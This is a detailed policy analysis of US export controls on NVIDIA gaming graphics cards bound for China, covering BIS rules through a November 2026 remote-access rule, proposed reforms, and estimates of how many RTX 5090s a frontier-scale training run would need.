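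In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added a performance density criterion, as Mondaq describes. BIS was targeting the A800 and H800, but the change also covered the RTX 4090, which had escaped control only because of its slow link, a drawback for large training jobs. BIS extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries and told exporters to expect refusals for China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), chips under the new thresholds that still defeat the purpose of the rule may fall into a "gray zone" where the exporter has to notify BIS before exporting them.

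NVIDIA could have relied on the licence exception to keep selling the RTX 4090 in China, but it designed the RTX 4090D instead. This suggests it didn't want the business to depend on BIS staying silent after every notice.

For data centres, NVIDIA designed the H20, a slowed H100 with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about half that of the RTX 4090D. But the H20 kept NVLink and has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which made the H20 very good for running language models, because a model has to read its parameters from memory again for each word it generates.

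The US government closed that gap in April 2025 with a letter to NVIDIA. The letter required a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The reported limit for memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes per second. Such a letter binds the company that receives it but does not change the text of 3A090, so outsiders can't easily know the exact limits.

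The reported limit on memory bandwidth seems to have affected gaming cards as well. The RTX 5090D has the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090, 1,792 gigabytes per second, but in August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2. The V2 has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and 384 data wires instead of 512. At 28 gigabits per second each, those wires carry 1,344 gigabytes per second, 4% under the reported limit. The TPP stayed at 4,750. Losing 8 gigabytes of memory may hurt developers more than the lower bandwidth, since they have to split a large model into more pieces.

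BIS then loosened the rules in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The policy covers the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. An H200 has 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090, so it would be odd for BIS to license the H200 and refuse the gaming card on grounds of speed, although a distributor of gaming cards might find the conditions hard to meet. A Chinese laboratory that can get H200s legally also has much less reason to use gaming cards.

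### What the rule of November 2026 does to gaming cards

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which binds exporters while the public can still comment, and it took effect three days later. Its main purpose, according to the announcement (BIS, 2026), is to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

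The rule doesn't change the technical parameters of the entries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The entries therefore cover the same gaming cards as before, and the table above is still correct.

The new duties affect gaming cards that were already controlled. They apply to everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, and to everything in 4A090, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, even though NVIDIA sells them for games, but not the RTX 4090D or either version of the RTX 5090D.

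The most important control is on end use. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the items are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that this threshold equals 758 H100s. The same division gives 1,790 RTX 5090s or 2,271 RTX 4090s. Because TPP overstates the training speed of gaming cards relative to H100s, the 1,790 RTX 5090s would have only half the peak training speed of the 758 H100s.

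No licence exceptions apply to this control, which covers data centres in any foreign country, including, as worded, China. For large server installations, it removes the advantage that the marketing test gave gaming cards. Before November, an exporter could have tried the notification route for 2,000 RTX 5090s bound for a Chinese data centre. Now, if the exporter knows where the cards are going, it has to apply for a licence.

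In export law, "knows" includes being aware of a high probability. Under the rule, BIS also expects exporters to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule should work reasonably well on a wholesaler who sells cards by the pallet to a server operator, but it will do very little about someone who buys four cards in a shop.

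The second change concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exports of covered chips to these countries now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. An RTX 5090 going to a computer shop in Singapore is a covered item. National Law Review reports that most licence exceptions are unavailable for the five countries but that several remain in some circumstances. If the exception for gaming cards is among them, the retail trade continues much as before. Otherwise, distributors need individual licences to supply gamers in São Paulo and Kuala Lumpur, even though the rule is about cloud computing.

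BIS also used the rule to reinterpret an older control on hardware exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, in BIS's view, those words have always covered hardware that a Chinese company pays for, as well as hardware in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing capacity. A group of RTX 5090s in Malaysia that serves one Chinese laboratory could therefore need a licence even below the 12 million threshold.

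Parts of this may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. The requirement for the five countries looks safer because it concerns physical shipments, which BIS has always controlled.

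As of December 2026, a distributor can send RTX 5090D V2s to a Chinese shop without a licence, as long as it has no reason to suspect a forbidden buyer or use. The original RTX 5090D is also outside 3A090, but NVIDIA itself can't ship it freely if the limits in the 2025 letter still apply. RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s need either a licence or an accepted notification. Holland & Knight's list of the licence exceptions that the November rule abolished does not include the one for gaming cards.

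### Should a chip's marketing decide?

When an export rule depends on what a product is for, the seller has a lot of influence over whether the rule applies. The rules would keep the RTX 4090D's chip out of Chinese data centres if NVIDIA described it differently. NVIDIA's driver licence bans data-centre use of the cards. The ban does little to keep them out of data centres, but it helps NVIDIA because it is evidence that the company doesn't market them for that purpose.

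IAPS nevertheless advised BIS to keep the distinction for now and to look for a technical definition that could replace it. Chip designers can adjust their products to fit almost any precise definition, and IAPS knew of no proposed definition that would withstand this.

The cards already on the market support IAPS's view. The simplest reform, deleting the special treatment of gaming cards and applying the data-centre thresholds to everything, would have BIS licensing ordinary gaming computers in more than 40 countries. The RTX 5070, for example, is a mid-range card that cost $549 at launch. NVIDIA advertises 988 AI TOPS for it, which works out to a TPP of 1,976. Its die measures 263 square millimetres, giving a performance density of 7.5, so the card would fall under 3A090.a, as the H100 does.

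BIS used link speed as a threshold in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A link-speed threshold also wouldn't separate the L40S, a server card, from the RTX 4090, since both have the same PCIe link. A memory bandwidth limit would catch the RTX 5090 before the L40S, because the 5090 has twice as much bandwidth. Exempting chips with graphics hardware would exempt the L40S too, since it uses a gaming die with all of that hardware. Memory capacity does separate today's products, with 24 or 32 gigabytes on the fastest gaming cards and 48 or more on their workstation and server relatives. But it is one of the easier things to change after purchase, and games will need more memory over time.

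A better candidate might be TPP measured with 32-bit accumulation. On that measure, the RTX 4090 scores about 2,640, the RTX 5090 about 3,350, and the L40S about 5,860. A line at 4,800 would separate the two gaming cards from the L40S regardless of how they are marketed. If NVIDIA lifted its training cap on the RTX 5090, the card would automatically cross that line, which doesn't happen under the present rule.

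The measure still wouldn't be robust. The L40, a server card that NVIDIA seems to have capped like a gaming card, scores only about 2,900 and would not be controlled. Programmers can also add up a few products at a time in 16 bits, then use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units to add each partial sum to a 32-bit total. This reduces speed and accuracy somewhat, but a determined designer could build a chip that relies on it. The measure would be useful as a supplement to the marketing test, but as a replacement it would probably work only until the next product generation.

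BIS could strengthen the marketing test with a presumption it already applies to chip factories. A factory making advanced chips for a designer that BIS hasn't approved or authorised must presume that the chips belong in 3A090.a and are for data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The November rule made that presumption harder to overcome. The presumption is effective against an unknown company with a suspicious chip, but NVIDIA could overcome it for the RTX 5090 by pointing to the millions of people who play games on its cards.

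### Restricting who can buy

If the definition is so hard to improve, BIS could keep it and be stricter about the buyers. IAPS recommended refusing licence exceptions for exports to entities on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, and to those closely tied to them by ownership or partnership. Listed entities normally can't benefit from licence exceptions anyway, so the recommendation matters mainly for the companies tied to them.

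In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. It soon suspended the rule, until 9 November 2026 according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a federal notice extending the suspension. Reviving the rule would not affect gamers, and it would stop a blacklisted firm from ordering cards through a subsidiary. The firm could still order through a friend's company, or keep its stake in the subsidiary at 49%. Refusing licence exceptions also has no effect on the RTX 5090D V2, which doesn't need one. For that card, BIS has to rely on the general licence requirement that comes with Entity List status.

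IAPS also proposed refusing exceptions for entire GPU models that are well suited to large AI jobs. This would end legal exports of the RTX 5090 to China by notification. Chinese gamers would lose little, because the substitute, the RTX 5090D, plays games almost as well. AI developers might lose little too, because the RTX 5090D has 29% lower TPP but may be no slower at ordinary training. The proposal would substantially restrict AI developers only if BIS also lowered the 4,800 TPP threshold or changed what it measures.

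It could matter more for future cards. A gaming card with 64 gigabytes of memory and no training cap would be a serious training chip. BIS could refuse the exception for that model without writing a new rule, but only if the card's TPP was at least 4,800, and the 300-trillion example shows that it might not be.

Sellers could do more to check their customers. A handful of American companies dominate the market for gaming cards, and IAPS wanted BIS to make proper customer checks a condition of using the exception. The November rule requires monthly reports for American-owned recipients in the five countries, and these must name the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Similar reports from distributors of gaming cards would make it much easier to notice, for example, a small firm in Kuala Lumpur that orders 3,000 RTX 5090s but has no shop. Bulk buyers would face more paperwork and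 delays, and shoppers would pay slightly higher prices.

The checks stop at the first sale to the public, however, and BIS needs staff to read the reports. IAPS described the bureau as understaffed and its tools as outdated, and supported its request for a 2025 budget of $223 million, up from $191 million. IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement together would cut the number of cards a Chinese stockpiler could acquire to about a third.

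Retail declarations, in which buyers sign a promise not to export a card, are meant to extend the checks to shop sales. News reports in October 2026 described them at Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so a shop that knows nothing of the buyer's plans normally doesn't need an export licence. The declaration changes the buyer's position more than the shop's. Someone who signs one and then ships cards to Shenzhen can hardly claim not to have known the rules, which makes a prosecution easier. Having to sign may also deter people who resell a few cards for a quick profit.

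Questioning buyers at the till takes a minute of an honest customer's time and some of their privacy. It is a very weak barrier to smugglers, who can lie, send other people, or shop in a country where nobody asks. Limiting the number of cards per customer would probably do more. At one card a visit, reaching the threshold in the November rule would take 1,790 purchases.

### Limiting what the card can do

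The remaining ideas build the restriction into the hardware, so that it applies wherever the card is used. NVIDIA tried something similar for commercial reasons in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. It released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, and soon added the limiter to other models.

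Within weeks of introducing the mining limiter, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that switched it off. Later that year, mining programs raised limited cards from about half of their full mining speed to about 70%, and by May 2022 they had restored the full speed. The limiter detected mining from a program's behaviour, and miners kept changing that behaviour. The halved Tensor Core rate, by contrast, is in its ninth year, and nobody seems to have removed it from a gaming card. It slows one type of arithmetic whatever the program's purpose, so disguising the program doesn't help. Games mostly don't need that arithmetic, so NVIDIA can slow it for every program with little effect on them.

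RAND, an American policy research organisation, has suggested two hardware limits that could justify exempting a chip from the controls. One restricts networking, so that a card works normally in a gaming computer but can't exchange data fast enough to join a large cluster. On accelerators, this would mean restricting NVLink to a fixed set of partner chips. Gaming cards instead send data to the computer's main memory, and can't detect whether it will end up on a screen or in another card.

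A cap on outgoing data alone might still work, because games mostly send data to the card and take little back. Some laptops do copy every finished frame out of the graphics chip, which takes about 4 gigabytes per second for a 4K screen at 120 frames per second. If NVIDIA set the cap at that rate, the 10-billion-parameter model from the first section would take 5 seconds instead of 0.31 to send the 20 gigabytes of results it produces per step. Gamers would barely notice the cap, but people who edit video or run scientific programs would, and they buy many of the most expensive cards. Developers would compress the results or exchange them less often, so the cap would make large training runs slower and more awkward without ruling them out. It would not affect the training of small models that fit on one card.

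RAND's other idea is a renewable licence on the chip. The card would do a set amount of work and then stop, or slow down, until it received a new digital code from the manufacturer or a regulator. This is the only proposal here that could act on a card after it had reached a Chinese data centre, since whoever issues the codes could refuse to renew them. It would also burden ordinary buyers the most. Every gamer's card would depend on a company continuing to issue codes, an outage or a dispute could disable hardware that people had paid for, and second-hand sales would become complicated.

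The licence would depend on the issuer's ability to distinguish a thousand gamers from one laboratory with a thousand accounts. A single successful attack on the code system could unlock every card of that design. To resist tampering, both of RAND's limits would also need new chips, so cards already sold would not change.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. As introduced, it had no general exclusion for consumer hardware. It defined its scope by control-list entries, including 3A090 and 4A090, so it would cover the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5090D V2. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't enact it before its term ends in January 2027, and a new version could easily cover a different set of cards.

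An H100 reporting its location as China is strong evidence of an export violation. An RTX 5090 doing so is weaker evidence, because an exporter may have shipped it lawfully after notifying BIS, or a student may have carried it there in a suitcase. A thousand RTX 5090s reporting from the same building would be stronger evidence. But gaming computers can work without an internet connection, and the authorities learn nothing from a card that never reports unless the law also requires such cards to stop working.

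## Counting the chips that a training run needs

A thousand RTX 5090s in one building would interest an export investigator, but they are far too few to train a frontier model. On reasonable assumptions, they would need about ten years to repeat the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The calculation takes one line:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

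The number of chips a training run needs is the run's total compute divided by the useful work one chip does over the whole run. An RTX 5090 peaks at 209.5 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit training with 32-bit running totals. At 30% utilisation, it does about 63 trillion useful FLOP per second, or about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding that to 2 × 10²⁵, a 90-day run would need about 41,000 cards.

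The table repeats this calculation for other chips and larger runs, always over 90 days. It assumes 30% utilisation for gaming cards, which have slower links between chips, and 40% for the H100. The run in the bottom row is about the size of the one that trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Training run | RTX 4090s | RTX 5090s | H100s |
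|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 52,000 | 41,000 | 6,500 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 259,000 | 205,000 | 32,500 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4) | 1.30 million | 1.02 million | 162,000 |

One H100 does the work of 6.3 RTX 5090s in this comparison, because it has 4.7 times the peak speed and achieves a larger share of that peak. If a gaming card costs a tenth as much as an H100, the gaming cards are about 37% cheaper in total. That figure excludes servers, networking and electricity, and a gaming cluster needs more of all three.

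### Estimating the size of a run

For a language model, the usual estimate of training FLOP is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with its 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's table. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

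Developers of closed models, whose parameters are secret, rarely publish these inputs. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from its hardware and training time, and that of several other models from their scores on standard tests. When it tried the second method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Any count of cards based on such an estimate is off by the same factor. If Epoch AI estimated from test scores that a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the true number of RTX 5090s needed could easily be 19,000 or 90,000.

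Running the formula backwards is a useful check. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs. If those were A100s running for 90 days, as outsiders commonly assume, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a utilisation of 35%, which is plausible. However, Epoch AI may have relied on similar reports about the hardware, which would weaken the check.

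### Errors that shrink the answer

Most mistakes with this formula make gaming cards look better than they are, because the figures NVIDIA features most prominently are the least relevant to training. The next table repeats the Grok 4 calculation for the RTX 5090 with some wrong inputs.

| Speed used in the formula | RTX 5090s | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense, 32-bit totals, 30% utilisation | 1,023,000 | (correct) |
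| Same, but with 16-bit totals | 512,000 | 2 |
| Correct peak, but 100% utilisation | 307,000 | 3.3 |
| Advertised 8-bit speed, with sparsity | 128,000 | 8 |
| Advertised "AI TOPS" (4-bit, with sparsity) | 64,000 | 16 |

The advertised figures overstate the gaming card's training speed by twice as large a factor as the H100's, so using them for both chips doubles the gaming card's apparent speed relative to the H100.

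CSIS mixed number formats when it compared American and Chinese computing capacity. It multiplied 2.21 million H100s in American laboratories by 4 petaflops each (a petaflop is a thousand trillion FLOP/s) and got about 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). It called this roughly 30 times China's national target of 300 exaflops. But 4 petaflops is the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, and *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the Chinese target in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so 2.21 million of them have 148 exaflops, about half of the Chinese target. Neither ratio is much use for judging who can train larger models, since almost nobody does the bulk of AI training in full 32-bit arithmetic.

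Counting cards instead of compute is similarly misleading. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), a data centre in Hebei province has 169 megawatts of computing equipment but only 32,000 H100-equivalents of compute, because it seems to use NVIDIA's H20. That chip has 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, so the site would need about 214,000 of them to reach that total. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 113,000 Huawei chips. Horinger therefore has two and a half times Zhangbei's compute with roughly half as many chips.

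### How far the assumptions move the result

The number of chips is inversely proportional to each term in the brackets. Extending the Grok 4-sized run from 90 to 180 days halves the requirement to 512,000 RTX 5090s, while a 60-day run needs 1.5 million. The 90-day run needs 1.5 million cards at 20% utilisation and 767,000 at 40%. A developer short of chips would choose a long run, but waiting a year or more for one model is risky when competitors release new ones every few months.

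Training in 8 bits reduces the number of RTX 5090s needed by less than half. It doubles the card's peak speed, with totals kept in 32 bits, to 419 trillion operations per second, but the number of cards would halve only if each card still achieved 30% of that higher peak.

If a training step takes 100 milliseconds at 30% utilisation in 16 bits, the arithmetic would take 30 milliseconds at full speed. The card spends the other 70 waiting for data and doing work that its Tensor Cores can't speed up. Using 8 bits cuts the 30 milliseconds to 15 but, in the worst case, leaves the other 70 unchanged. The step then takes 85 milliseconds, and the run needs 870,000 cards instead of 1.02 million. The saving should be larger in practice, because 8-bit numbers also take less time to move. A fair range for 8-bit training is therefore 512,000 to 870,000 RTX 5090s, compared with 81,000 to 130,000 H100s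 by the same reasoning.

These factors multiply. With 180 days, 40% utilisation and the full benefit of 8-bit training, about 190,000 RTX 5090s would be enough for a Grok 4-sized run. With 60 days, 15% utilisation and 16-bit training, the run would take 3.1 million. The low figure requires all three favourable assumptions to hold at once, so about a million remains a sensible central estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

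### The size of a frontier run in 2026

There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any individual closed frontier model released in 2026. The two remaining ways to guess it give very different answers.

One way to estimate the size of a future training run is to extend the trend in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would put the largest run at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Training at that size would take around ten million RTX 5090s. Forecasters did not treat even a fifth of that compute as certain. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model before June 2027.

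The other way is to start from what a leading developer reports. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) cited Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and that many used considerably less. According to a clarification that backslashN cites, the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

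If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a model near the frontier, a training run needs about 205,000 RTX 5090s, a fiftieth of what the trend implies. backslashN called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, and the same concern applies to export controls. But the figure is based on Anthropic's own methods and data, and a developer with worse methods would need more compute for the same result. The training total for a finished model also doesn't normally include failed runs and experiments.

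The number of gaming cards needed depends on the goal. Matching the world's largest training run may take millions, while matching the abilities of a good 2026 model may take a few hundred thousand and a lot of expertise. The second goal probably matters more to a government worried about what Chinese AI can do.

### Real clusters, measured in gaming cards

xAI's first large site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is fairly close to the 162,000 H100s that the formula gives for Grok 4. The company's newer site had 278,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and has had 1.11 million since June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

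The largest site in China that Epoch AI has described is much smaller. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips at a campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may own and use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site at 81,000.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment, MW | RTX 5090s with the same peak | Power of those cards alone, MW |
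|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | not listed | 0.94 million | 543 |
| Colossus 2, January 2026 | 278,000 | 239 | 1.31 million | 755 |
| Colossus 2, since June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 5.25 million | 3,020 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, 2026 | 123,000 | 221 | 0.58 million | 334 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 0.38 million | 220 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, 2026 | 32,000 | 169 | 0.15 million | 87 |

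The conversion uses the RTX 5090's speed with 32-bit accumulation, so each card counts as 0.21 of an H100. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reaches almost the same figure for Colossus 2 by a different method, estimating that the site was equivalent to 280,000 H200s as of March 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so matching the site would take about 1.3 million RTX 5090s. If the gaming cards run at 30% utilisation and the H200s at 40%, the number rises to nearly 1.8 million.

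A whole site is also a poor measure of a single training run, because companies run many jobs at once. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim about a single run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips are about as fast as the ones at Horinger, matching their combined peak speed would take around 170,000 RTX 5090s.

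The number of cards needed to match the largest site also keeps growing, because the record for site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Someone who spent the first half of 2026 collecting 1.3 million RTX 5090s to match Colossus 2 would have ended up with a quarter of the site's expanded capacity. Matching China's own sites would take fewer cards. About 580,000 RTX 5090s would equal the peak speed of the VNET campus.

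The Chinese figures are less certain than they appear in the table. An Epoch AI table from around June 2026 listed Alibaba Zhangbei at 130,000 H100-equivalents, four times the July estimate. Other large sites may be missing. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, a description of Epoch AI's method, the dataset covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, although it concentrates on the largest sites.

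### Electricity

The 1.02 million RTX 5090s needed for a Grok 4-sized run would draw 588 megawatts at 575 watts each. RTX 4090s would draw nearly the same total, because each card uses less power but the run needs more of them. The 162,000 H100s needed for the same run would draw 114 megawatts at 700 watts each. Most of the fivefold difference comes from the gaming cards' lower energy efficiency, and the rest from their lower assumed utilisation.

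The other parts of a server also draw power, which narrows the gap between the two clusters. NVIDIA rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, almost twice the draw of the chips alone. At that rating, the H100 cluster would draw 207 megawatts. Gaming cards would use simpler servers. If those added a quarter to the cards' own power (a guess), the gaming cluster would draw 735 megawatts.

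Cooling requires additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the whole site's peak demand. The gaming cluster would then need 880 to 1,030 megawatts and the H100 cluster 250 to 290 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI puts San Diego's average electricity demand at about 800 megawatts.

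Operators could reduce power use by limiting the power of each card. If halving the power slowed the RTX 5090 by only 13%, as with the RTX PRO 6000, the run would need about 1.18 million cards but only 338 megawatts for the cards themselves. But buying 15% more cards may not be worthwhile when cards are harder to get than electricity.

Electricity is unlikely to stop such a project in China. Drawing 950 megawatts for 90 days would cost about $160 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a million RTX 5090s cost $2 billion at their American launch price. Xataka reads Epoch AI's work on Horinger as evidence that China is short of chips, not power. Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus alone could have 700 megawatts of computing equipment in 2027.

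The power demand of a million gaming cards makes the project harder to hide. Epoch AI often estimates a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and a cluster of this size would need more than three times the power of the VNET campus. CSIS suggests that China could conceal AI clusters among other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. That might disguise the demand on the grid, but the cluster would still need enough cooling equipment for 735 megawatts of servers. Spreading the cards over eight sites would keep each site below 100 megawatts, where Epoch AI finds data centres harder to spot, but the cards would then have to exchange results over long distances.

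### What US export law calls a supercomputer

News stories about gaming cards sometimes mention supercomputers, a term that in US export law covers machines far smaller than a frontier AI cluster. BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A note to the definition gives the example of racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet that cover 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out to 400 racks.

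An RTX 5090 has 21,760 ordinary arithmetic units. Each does two operations per clock cycle at about 2.41 billion cycles per second, so the card can do 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Reaching 200 petaflops takes about 1,900 of these cards, or about 2,400 RTX 4090s, which do 83 trillion operations per second each. Either set of cards fits easily into 400 racks.

On the 32-bit test, a gaming card counts for more than an H100, which does 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. On the 64-bit test it counts for less, and reaching the threshold of 100 petaflops would take more than 60,000 RTX 5090s. The definition suits scientific machines like Frontier, which ITIF's *A New Frontier* (2022) describes as the world's fastest supercomputer at the time. Frontier reached 1,102 petaflops, eleven times the 64-bit threshold, with 74 cabinets on just over 4,000 square feet.

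The supercomputer label matters legally because BIS requires a licence for many chips and computers, including some outside entry 3A090, if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. Two thousand separate gaming computers in a large internet café would not count, because the cards have to work together. BIS defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function".

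In 2010, the US Air Force Research Laboratory linked PlayStation 3 consoles into a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster, in Rome, New York. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) lists 1,760 PlayStation processors and 168 graphics processors, while *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) gives a count of 1,716 consoles. According to Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010), the cluster cost about $2 million, which the laboratory put at 5% to 10% of the price of an equivalent machine built from scratch.

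Condor could do 500 trillion operations per second, and *US Air Force connects 1,760 PlayStation 3's to build supercomputer* (2010) placed it about 33rd in the world. That ranking is probably too high, because the usual list of the fastest supercomputers uses measured 64-bit speed. Condor's figure is almost certainly a 32-bit peak, and the PlayStation's processor was much slower in 64 bits. The Air Force wanted the machine for jobs such as processing radar data and satellite images, which divide fairly well into separate pieces. Training a large model requires far more communication between chips.

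Five RTX 5090s now match Condor's peak speed, and meeting the legal definition would take 400 Condors. A cluster of 1,900 RTX 5090s would meet it, but at 30% utilisation it would need more than five years for a training run the size of GPT-4's and about 130 years for one the size of Grok 4's. It could still be useful for smaller models. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model from 2024, took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and the same cluster could finish a run of that size in a little over three months.

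## Estimating how much speed gaming cards lose in a large cluster

The estimate that a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about a million RTX 5090s assumes that each card achieves 30% of its peak speed. Researchers have measured 50% to 75% on small groups of gaming cards, but nobody seems to have published a measurement for thousands. Estimating that percentage for a large cluster therefore requires working out how engineers would split the model, how much data the cards would then exchange, and which delays grow with the number of cards.

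### What has to fit in memory

In the usual setup, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter itself and two hold its gradient, which is used to calculate how to change it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that keep the changes steady. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes of this training state, which takes 47 cards of 24 gigabytes, 35 cards of 32 gigabytes or 14 H100s.

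Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of a prediction, which the computer uses again to calculate the gradients. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one text of 16,000 tokens produces 68 gigabytes of activations in an 8-billion-parameter model, more than two RTX 5090s can hold. Engineers usually discard most of the activations and calculate them again later. This increases the arithmetic by up to a third, but on an RTX 4090 it was still 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as fetching a layer's activations from the server's main memory.

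The server can also keep the training state in main memory and update the parameters on its CPU. The update takes about 10 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. The cards can keep working during the update if they use parameters that are one step out of date, which did no harm in earlier experiments.

### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, every card holds a copy of the model and processes different texts from the other cards. The cards then average their gradients so all the copies change in the same way. Data parallelism works on its own only if the whole model fits on one card.

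Sharding removes that restriction by storing only a slice of the training state on each card. Slicing the running averages adds no traffic, but slicing the parameters does, because every card has to collect each layer from the others before using it. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite a measurement in which DeepSpeed, a widely used sharding library, spent about 70% of its time on communication when run on servers with gaming cards.

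Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers on one card, the next layers on another, and so on. Only the activations at each boundary, and later their gradients, travel between cards. But the last card has nothing to do until the first texts reach it, and the first card waits at the end. With S stages and M small batches of text per step, the idle share is (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1), so 4 stages and 12 batches leave the cards idle 20% of the time. Uneven stages increase the idle share. Luo, Gao and colleagues found idle shares of up to 30% with existing methods.

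Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several cards. Each card calculates part of a result, and the cards combine the parts twice per layer during the prediction and twice more during the gradient calculation. If a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token is split across eight cards, each card sends about 9.2 megabytes per token, around 280 times as much as it would send and receive across one pipeline boundary.

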